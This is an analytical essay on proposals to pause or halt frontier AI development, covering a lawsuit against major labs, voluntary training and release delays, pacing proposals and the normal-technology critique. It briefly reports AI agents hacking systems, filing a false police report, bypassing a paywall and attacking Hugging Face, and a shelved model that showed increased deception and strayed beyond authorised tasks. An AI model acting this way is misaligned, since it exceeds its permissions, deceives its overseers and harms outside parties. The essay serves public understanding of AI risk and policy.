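On 12 November 2026, the non-profits Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. Represented by Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, they asked the court to halt the companies' AI development, a remedy close to the ban that Congress had not passed. Yet the Alliance had declined to endorse the superintelligence bill in September, and its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, had told Roll Call seven weeks before the lawsuit that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

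The plaintiffs want an injunction. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported that this court order would prevent the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes the target as the most advanced models. The title of the plaintiffs' own press release, Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), goes on to specify systems that "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks". A judge would have to choose between these descriptions, because a routine chatbot update is a new model but may do nothing to spread bioweapons. An injunction matching any of the descriptions would leave existing models on the market.

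The claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Californians use it against misleading prices and hidden fees, but its wording is very broad. A court can issue an order against a company that merely "proposes to engage" in a forbidden practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence.

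Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies partly on past incidents. It opens with the July incident at OpenAI, and the plaintiffs then allege that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library in New Mexico, got into an Australian government healthcare database, filed a false report with the Philadelphia police, and bypassed a paywall around vote counts in Georgia. They add that companies were investigating thousands of similar events.

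The plaintiffs rely even more on what the companies' leaders have said. They quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly". They also cite Elon Musk on "civilization destruction" and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They write of these warnings that "Defendants are not wrong." One sentence of the complaint, quoted by Swenson, combines the two pictures of AI: "unsafe products — much less ones that could kill us all".

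### What a judge would have to decide

The judge may first ask whether the non-profits can sue. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. In 2023 the California Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to meet this requirement with the staff time it had spent opposing an insurer's policy. Campaign groups that have spent money responding to AI could try the same argument.

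Plaintiffs who claim that a practice is unlawful normally have to identify another law that it breaks. No American law prohibits superintelligence, as S. 5493 would. Laws against hacking look more promising, but they generally apply to someone who breaks into a computer knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The plaintiffs would have to argue that a company is responsible if it keeps running systems that it knows may carry out such attacks.

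A practice can also be unfair without breaking another law. In consumer cases, many California courts weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness. The warnings of extinction could matter a great deal under this test, because even a small chance of killing everyone would outweigh the benefits of a better chatbot. Lawyers can generally use a party's own statements as evidence against it, so the companies could not easily keep their executives' remarks out of court.

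Such remarks show that the companies knew about a danger, but they are only guesses about its size. Altman was speaking before OpenAI had built anything. Amodei's 25 per cent covered the whole future of AI, including biological attacks, and a judge would need to know how much of that risk would come from Anthropic's next model. The judge would also need to know how much of the risk an order against five companies would remove, since it would not bind their competitors in China or elsewhere. Executives may also stop giving such warnings if they expect them to be used as evidence in court.

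Anthropic told investors, in documents for its stock-market listing, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. This evidence is better suited to a court, because courts usually prefer to award damages after an injury and issue injunctions when damages would not be enough. If a company says its product could cause more damage than anyone could pay for, a judge has a conventional reason to act beforehand. The same reason would apply equally to a badly located chemical plant, so it doesn't depend on AI having goals or taking humanity's place.

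The incidents support a narrower order than the plaintiffs want. A judge persuaded by the attack on Hugging Face could bar the companies from running autonomous agents on internet-connected machines until outside experts had checked the safeguards. To stop the training of all new frontier models, the judge would have to accept that no such precaution is adequate. The plaintiffs argue that none is, because the companies do not understand their systems and have no reliable way to control them. A judge who agreed only that current safeguards were poor might order better ones instead.

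California judges sometimes decline cases under this law that would require them to make complex economic policy, and halting a large part of the technology industry would surely require that. The plaintiffs can point out that Congress has done little and that waiting for it is also a choice. But S. 5493 would create a department with staff to examine models, whereas a court would have to supervise the halt using expert witnesses and whatever the companies disclosed.

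An injunction would not need an end date. A California court can modify or lift one when the facts or the law change materially, so the companies could return to court with evidence that their methods had improved. They would carry the burden of proof, as a drug company does, but would have no published standard to meet. According to Bot Mutiny, no defendant had responded to the suit and no court had ruled on it by 13 November.

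Four of the companies already faced a lawsuit for the opposite reason. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September antitrust suit that accused them of coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers. Both suits present AI as a product, but the antitrust suit accuses the companies of cheating the public by slowing development, and the other by continuing it. A company that stopped under a court order would have a good defense against the antitrust claim, since obeying an injunction is not an agreement with competitors. That defense would not cover a company that chose to slow down in step with its rivals.

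## AI companies that delay their own models

A company can halt its own work without a law, treaty or court order, and in the autumn of 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic did so. OpenAI withheld a finished model from its customers. Anthropic also delayed training a new model and limited what its own researchers could do with new models. Drug companies often hold back a product that has tested badly, but they have less reason than AI companies to delay making one in the laboratory.

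### Holding back a release and holding back development

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It reportedly showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

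AI companies have delayed releases since the industry's main products were first developed. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed its first version of Claude by about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. A company can keep a deceptive model off the market without believing that AI could replace humanity. The weakness of such a delay is that the company writes the standard, runs the tests and loses money if the model fails them.

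A development hold stops work inside the company. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment. CEO Dario Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

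Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model covers only research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use the model immediately, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Amodei presented these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Such holds exist because a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. According to Fudan University's summary of an Anthropic document, by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its internal software, up from less than 10% before early 2025. A release hold would not stop a model in that role from damaging the company's systems or speeding up the building of its successor, and it would not stop a thief from copying the weights as soon as they existed.

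These reasons assume less about AI than they may seem to. Postponing training until the weights are secure assumes only that the model could do harm if it were stolen. The 14-day wait, like a law against recursive self-improvement, assumes only that AI can make research move faster than people can check the results.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, wants a longer development hold. Speaking as a private citizen in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argued that AI companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can secure their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and the American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. He puts the chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year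 at one in three. His reason for the hold depends on something close to the successor framing, but the condition for ending it does not, because security experts can test whether a company's secrets are secure without predicting how a superintelligence would behave.

| Delay | Reason | What stops | Trigger | Exit condition | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor alignment | Release of one model | Internal tests | Meeting company standards | OpenAI |
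| Anthropic's release pause | Misuse | General release of new frontier models | Company's judgment | Better misuse filters | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Theft of weights, imperfect alignment | Pretraining of the next model | Company's judgment | At least six weeks | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Recursive self-improvement | Use of a new model in capabilities research | A model that advances the frontier | 14 days | Anthropic |
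| Amodei's proposed speed limit | Recursive self-improvement | The same, at every frontier company | A model with significantly greater capabilities | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides | Government agency |

### Earlier promises to pause

AI companies had promised development holds years before Anthropic carried one out. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into levels by how dangerous they were. If a model reached a level before Anthropic had the safeguards for it, the company would temporarily stop training more powerful models. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published that December, the company would not release a model whose risk remained "high" after safeguards, and would not further develop one whose risk remained "critical". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model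 at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself.

Both companies later weakened these promises because of competition. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training even if its rivals continued. Under the new policy, it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic argued that a careful company that stopped alone would merely leave AI development to less careful ones. That may be true, but the new promise is weakest when the race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

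Anthropic's delay of November 2026 went further than a sceptic might have expected from the revised policy. It also shows that a voluntary halt lacks a clear trigger. Amodei described the delay as a precaution rather than a response to an event, so outsiders cannot tell what would cause Anthropic to delay again.

### Amodei's case for slowing without stopping

In his September essay, Amodei cited the start of recursive self-improvement and the attack on Hugging Face as reasons for slowing down. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models then could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so he compared studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability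 could greatly reduce the risk if companies spend it on alignment.

He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, as some banks do with supervisors who work inside them. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support because competition law makes some agreements difficult. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has since begun working with such evaluators.

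Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's idea within a day, although Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had opposed slowing down. More than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, also signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI. The AI Daily Brief saw merit in the complaint that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. Their best answer is that a law would bind their competitors too.

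The November essay turned the plan into an outline for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei set out five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block both releases and internal training.
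- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei's proposed speed limit would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The limit is meant to draw a line between harmless uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data, which companies have had models do for years, and full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor, which builds another in turn, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon.

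This is easier to apply than a ban on recursive self-improvement, which Casar has proposed without defining the term. An inspector would have to decide whether a model was significantly more capable than the last one and whether researchers were using it to improve the next one. The second question could still be hard to answer, because making a model better at following instructions is alignment research but also makes the model more useful. A company could therefore describe much of its capabilities work as safety work.

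A waiting period, like the 30 days before a first drug trial, does little good unless somebody uses it to look for problems. Amodei's proposal includes evaluators to do this and a power to block internal training, but Anthropic's own 14 days would leave the evaluators very little time.

He still rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Competition with authoritarian states is a good argument against an American pause that China ignores, but not against one that both countries could verify. The benefits are a stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a delay of a few years. His position therefore rests mostly on the belief that companies can make AI safe while they continue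 to build it.

Amodei defends that belief by saying that the risks depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Manufacturers think about defects in the same way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this an "operational excellence" theory of alignment. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks Anthropic's best practices fall far short of what superintelligence would need. He also objects that the company is racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, which encourages its rivals to race too.

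### How much time the delays would buy

Six weeks may postpone dangerous AI by only a few days. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, modelled the effects of Anthropic's measures and of the proposed law. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the results:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
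|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

The project estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay. The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research continues. Engineers could presumably keep testing new methods on existing models, and would start the postponed run with better methods. Lifland thinks the project's model slightly underestimates the effect.

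All these figures are medians from wide distributions, and they depend on generous assumptions about the waiting periods. The project assumed that the company would keep up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress. It also assumed that the legal speed limit began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model, although Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. The figures also depend on the project's expectation that AI will dramatically speed up its own development.

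The estimate measures how long the delay would postpone dangerous AI, but Anthropic said it was delaying to prepare for it. According to Parekh, the company had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether this work will stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the next model, but if it does, the six-week delay will have been worth far more than three days.

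In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argued that Anthropic's waits would gain little time. He supposed that Anthropic would train six more generations of Claude before it could no longer stop its AI from taking control, and that no progress happened during the waits. Six waits of 14 days would then give humanity 84 extra days. He compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop even if its rivals don't, because he thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it.

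The AI Futures Project also wants a pause, but as the first step in a negotiation. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to agree on an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

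Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, while Lifland thinks many years are necessary. But Amodei also says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If China did not slow down, even one extra year could use up that lead, so Amodei's plan needs Chinese cooperation or tighter export controls almost as much as Lifland's does. Lifland's plan has a similar problem, because governments rarely complete a major treaty in less than a year, and a pause would use up the lead while they negotiated.

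### Expecting superintelligence and opposing a pause

Some people who expect superintelligence and take seriously the danger that it will escape human control still oppose a general pause. The successor framing supports a pause only for those who also believe that people would use the time to make AI safer and that the gain would justify the delay.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026), doubts that people would use a pause well. When Sanders quoted his description of the July incident in support of a pause, Patel replied that pausing now would make an AI takeover more likely. He also asked, "Pause to do what?" (quoted in Tech Times UK, *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'*, 2026). He would, however, support a pause just before AI began to improve itself rapidly, to ensure that the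 systems involved were well monitored, aligned and able to align their successors.

Patel also warned that a global pause would be hard to sustain and that computing power would keep accumulating during it. Whoever resumed development could then train a much larger model than before, and AI might improve in one jump instead of several smaller steps that people could study. This is a strong objection to halting training alone, but a weaker one to Sanders's whole programme, because his separate bill would also stop the construction of AI data centres.

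Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make the danger of advanced AI widely known, thinks waiting would do more harm than most advocates of a pause acknowledge. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

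He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that with a safe superintelligence they would have about 1,400, because everyone's risk of dying would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit falls to 33%.

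This compares launching at once with never launching. People can also wait while researchers reduce the risk, and Bostrom calculated how long they should do so if each year of work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk:

| Risk removed each year | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
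| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 6.8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

If the initial risk of catastrophe is 50% and each year of work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, waiting a year at first cuts the risk by five percentage points. The average person has about a one-in-40 chance of dying during that year, but this matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so the expected loss is about 1.25 points. Waiting is clearly worthwhile at this stage. As the risk falls, each further year of work reduces it by less, and the people who die waiting are more likely to have missed a successful launch. The two effects balance after 9.4 years, when launching becomes the best choice in the model despite a chance of about 19% that it kills everyone.

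Few people would accept those odds for their whole species, partly because the model leaves out much of what they care about. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, though in 2003 he had shown that very long delays could be worthwhile for the sake of future generations. The model also treats one person's extra centuries as compensation for another's death. By the same arithmetic, it would be right to kill 97% of people for certain if the other 3% then lived for 1,400 years. Häggström called the paper's position abhorrent.

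Bostrom's conclusions are more favorable to pauses than the 97% figure suggests, though he does not claim that his numbers settle policy. When he also assumes that researchers learn fastest once they have the actual system, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. In one example, where AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 20%, the best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months. If people could also speed up development, they would do better to build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. On this reasoning, Anthropic's 14-day wait comes at the right stage but is far too short, and postponing pretraining is less useful. However, the plan works only if people can safely study a finished AGI, and Yudkowsky denies that anyone could safely study a superhuman one.

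Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Poorly designed rules could burden safety researchers with paperwork without making AI any safer. Supporters of a pause could accept both arguments and still dispute that 2026 is too early.

Others fear that development would never restart. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress now depends on vast investment, which would be hard to revive if a pause scared investors away. Progress would then depend on slow improvements in computer chips, and humanity might miss its best chance of building superintelligence. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

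Investors have so far tolerated small delays. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its six-week delay, but that is a poor guide to how investors would react to a worldwide halt. A halt could well cause a crash, though this need not end AI development for good. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that people would stop for an extremely long time, because they are unlikely to forget a technology with such large benefits. She compares the fear to that of someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If investment took ten years to recover, Bostrom would have to count the deaths in those years as a harm of the halt, while Lifland would get many of the years he wants for alignment research.

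## The normal-technology view of pauses and bans

Amodei and Patel expect superintelligence and still oppose a general halt. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose a halt because they think people can keep control of AI without one. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely. But they distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change the world, and think people can withhold power from even a very capable system. People who fear superintelligence doubt this, so they concentrate on giving AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit AI's power with ordinary engineering methods, such as audits, fail-safes, and permissions that give a program only the access its task requires.

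### Protection that could do harm

Narayanan and Kapoor borrow the word "nonproliferation" from nuclear policy for measures that limit who can have powerful AI. These include licences to build or distribute models, export controls on chips, and a ban on publishing model weights. Such measures appeal to people who expect superintelligence, because governments can watch a few developers more easily than thousands.

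Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, pauses and bans would make society less safe. With fewer models available, more applications would depend on the same one, and an attacker who found a flaw in it could attack them all, much as worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s. Hospitals and software firms would lose tools for finding their own weaknesses, while serious attackers trained their own models. Only researchers at a few companies would have the deep access to models that some safety research needs. Power would also become more concentrated, and Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people using AI to exploit others than about AI acting by itself.

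This argument works better against licensing than against a worldwide pause. A halt to all large training runs would stop the leading companies while smaller ones caught up, so it need not concentrate the market. Defenders could keep the models they already have but would not get better ones. Somebody would also have to enforce the halt, and MIRI's draft treaty would concentrate power by giving that job to a body that the United States and China control.

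The opposite policy, publishing powerful models, would strengthen a society's defences if AI is a normal technology but could release something uncontrollable if it isn't. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that governments can find a sensible compromise between the two views of AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual way of deciding under uncertainty, which is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the policy with the best total. By this method, if a halt would certainly prevent a catastrophe 1,000 times as harmful as the halt itself, it is worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 0.1%. But forecasters' estimates of that chance often differ by factors of ten or more, and Narayanan and Kapoor think none has a sound basis. Car insurers have records of similar accidents and poker players have an exact model of the game, but AI forecasters have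 no comparable records or model.

"AI as Normal Technology" favors policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if its assumptions are wrong. These include early-warning systems, compulsory reports of AI accidents, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, interprets the essay as saying that new AI safety laws would be premature. That interpretation is too strong, since a government can hardly make accident reports compulsory without a law.

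Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban that makes sense only to those who expect AI to displace humanity would violate this principle. The principle is less helpful when the restricted activity endangers others. For example, no one asked Hugging Face whether it accepted OpenAI's belief that its test was safe, and Hugging Face could reasonably have rejected that belief.

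### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

The journalist Derek Thompson argued in May 2026 that AI might justify "extraordinary" regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan answered on 21 May in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, with an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute also published. They treat "extraordinary" as a matter of degree and give three marks of such a measure:

- **Precaution.** It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, rather than harm that has occurred.
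- **Misplaced burden.** It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
- **Bypassing normal government.** It relies on one-sided authority, such as an emergency declaration or executive order, and so avoids democratic checks.

A measure can be extraordinary without having all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger its justification must be. Kapoor and Narayanan do not rule out precaution, but they ask for a stronger argument when the evidence of harm is thin, and a stronger one still if a less restrictive remedy would work. The marks don't depend on a particular view of what AI is, so someone who expects superintelligence could also use them to compare proposals.

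| Halt | Precaution | Misplaced burden | Bypassing normal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical hold on a drug trial | Yes, often before anyone is hurt | Mostly no, though patients may lose a treatment | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, though some agents have already hacked computers | Yes for misuse, no for a company's own agents | No |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Yes | No | No, since it uses no state power |

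Precaution alone doesn't make regulation extraordinary. Drug regulation is highly precautionary, since the FDA can stop a trial merely because it has too little information to judge the risks, yet it is widely seen as normal. Congress gave the FDA its powers by statute, and a company whose trial is on hold knows how to get the hold lifted. Drug approval was also a drastic change in 1938, and may seem normal now partly because it is familiar.

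The superintelligence bill is harder to classify because who bears the burden depends on the harm. A developer is directly responsible if its own agents break into someone's computers, but has only made the tool if criminals use its model to break into a hospital's systems. On this count, a halt justified by loss of control is less extraordinary than one justified by misuse. That is awkward for Kapoor and Narayanan, who consider catastrophic loss of control the more speculative danger. Their 2026 essay deals almost entirely with misuse.

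The bill would not bypass normal government either, since Congress would have to pass it and a department would write the rules. By the three marks, it is no more extraordinary than a law requiring a licence for each new model. Yet it could send people to prison for 20 years and outlaw the best models now on sale. The marks also need to cover how much a measure stops, for how long, and what would end it.

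Anthropic's delay has only the mark of precaution, since Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. But the marks are a poor guide to private halts, because Kapoor and Narayanan were writing about governments that do too much. The main complaint about Anthropic's delay is instead that no outsider could require it or stop the company from ending it early.

Some halts have none of these features. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT in 2023 after a data breach. OpenAI was responsible for the service, and the Garante used its existing powers under European law.

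### The halts the view allows

Narayanan and Kapoor approve of some halts. They think the threat of losing a licence keeps self-driving car companies careful, and that Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo largely because it lost its licence. They also praise the curbs on trading that American regulators introduced after the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The curbs included circuit breakers, which at first stopped trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. Such a pause has a clear trigger and a fixed end, and regulators can impose it without predicting what trading software might become.

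| Measure | Narayanan and Kapoor's position |
|---|---|
| Taking a failing system out of use, or revoking its operator's licence | Ordinary regulation |
| Voluntary testing before release | Mild, and useful if it gives defenders time to prepare |
| Export controls on chips | Modest, but poor at keeping dangerous abilities from spreading |
| Restricting access to an advanced model for a short time | Possibly helpful, but no lasting answer |
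| Government approval of every release, or a ban on published weights | Opposed without a very strong justification |
| Limits on fully automated AI research | A promising target for regulation, according to Narayanan |

Their position on chip export controls has softened. In 2025 they listed them among the nonproliferation measures policymakers should reject, but in 2026 they wrote that countries routinely restrict sensitive exports and that reasonable people can disagree about where to draw the line. They have never extended the argument to military AI, which they left out of the 2025 essay because governments keep so much of it secret.

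None of this supports the pause proposed in 2023 or the 2025 prohibition. Both would restrict development of a whole class of systems before anyone had found a defect in a particular one. But the table is consistent with a regulator delaying a single model that had failed a test, if the regulator had legal authority and the delay gave defenders time to fix something.

### One chokepoint and a few months

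Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting access to AI relies on a single chokepoint. Enriched uranium is a good chokepoint for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs it and it is very hard to make. Even so, governments have needed a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force to keep the bomb from spreading. The methods for building AI are widely known, and in May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the best ones. If governments relied on restrictions alone, one cheaper training method could defeat them, and nobody would have prepared for the result.

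Some supporters of a halt think AI does have a chokepoint. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and founder of the organisation Evitable, argues that governments can stop AI if they target the chips (Krueger, 2026, in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*). The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also sees leverage in the chip supply chain (Carlsmith, 2026, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*).

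The two sides are partly talking about different problems. Training a new frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, but copying a finished one takes only a few hard drives. Controlling chips could therefore delay abilities that no model has yet, while doing little to contain abilities that have already leaked. That makes it more useful against superintelligence than against today's cybercriminals. Carlsmith also concedes that better algorithms would make any uncontrolled chips increasingly dangerous, so even effective controls would weaken over time.

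The value of a few months' delay depends on what people do in that time. Suppose a new model can exploit a flaw in hospital software, and freely available models will be able to do the same four months later. Restricting the new model is very valuable if hospitals can install a patch in three months, but nearly useless if they need three years.

Events in cryptography tested this point in December 2026. After AI had contributed to advances in code-breaking, the US government and eight technology companies urged everyone to switch quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, warned that some new abilities could have terrifying consequences if American companies with closed models did not have a large lead. Replacing weak encryption fits the resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, which means preparing society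 to withstand and recover from harm. But the replacement takes time, and a lead over attackers can provide some of it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this when they say that testing before release can help defenders. They criticise governments that gain a few months and then don't use them.

### Would restrictions keep growing?

Kapoor and Narayanan also expect restrictions to escalate. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous ability from spreading would have to control published weights, and then paid access to closed models. It would probably need a licensing system, and might end up deciding what research people could publish. Each new digital technology could bring a demand for more powers, whereas nuclear controls did not need rebuilding every few years. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop, and whether they would accept measures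 such as limiting the movement of AI researchers between countries.

Proponents of the normal-technology view use encryption as their main historical example. In the 1990s the US government feared that criminals would use encryption to hide from the police, so it restricted exports of strong encryption and proposed that products include a "backdoor" for officials. It also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption method on T-shirts to show how hard the technology was to contain. Court rulings and government decisions eventually undid the restrictions, and strong encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

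The restrictions measurably weakened security for foreign customers. The government generally allowed companies to export web browsers only with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher found one of these keys by trying possible values on borrowed computers for about a week. The government intended the restrictions to hinder criminals, but criminals could get stronger software elsewhere.

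The example is good evidence against trying to restrict something that anyone can copy, but weaker evidence about training frontier models, which requires a large data centre. It also doesn't show that restrictions must keep growing, because these ones shrank. Another of Kapoor and Narayanan's examples also involves a restriction that shrank. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. In biology, American restrictions on gain-of-function research grew from three types of virus in 2014 to all biological agents in 2026, but NIH began to relax its rules for recombinant DNA within a few years of issuing them.

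Kapoor and Narayanan's challenge to specify a limit is fair, and some supporters have met it. Scher and colleagues would restrict AI research and track the people who used to do it, which is roughly what the two feared. Finke's proposed cap would lapse unless governments renewed it. An expiry date is a practical but incomplete answer to the worry about escalation, because legislators can keep renewing the law.

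Grace rejects the worry altogether, arguing that regulating AI too much does far less harm than regulating it too little. That follows if dangerous AI might kill everyone soon. Someone who doubts this would weigh the ordinary harms a restriction prevents against the ordinary benefits it blocks, and the lost benefits might be greater.

### Thompson and the critics who call AI abnormal

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) accepts much of the normal-technology view. He calls the 2025 essay one of the wisest things he has read about AI and agrees that employment figures look normal so far. But he worries that AI might begin to improve itself. Cars changed the world, he writes, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who sees a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028.

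According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, Thompson also argues that AI's emergent abilities bring risks that even its developers don't foresee, and that this could justify keeping some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that he never defines the restrictions he has in mind.

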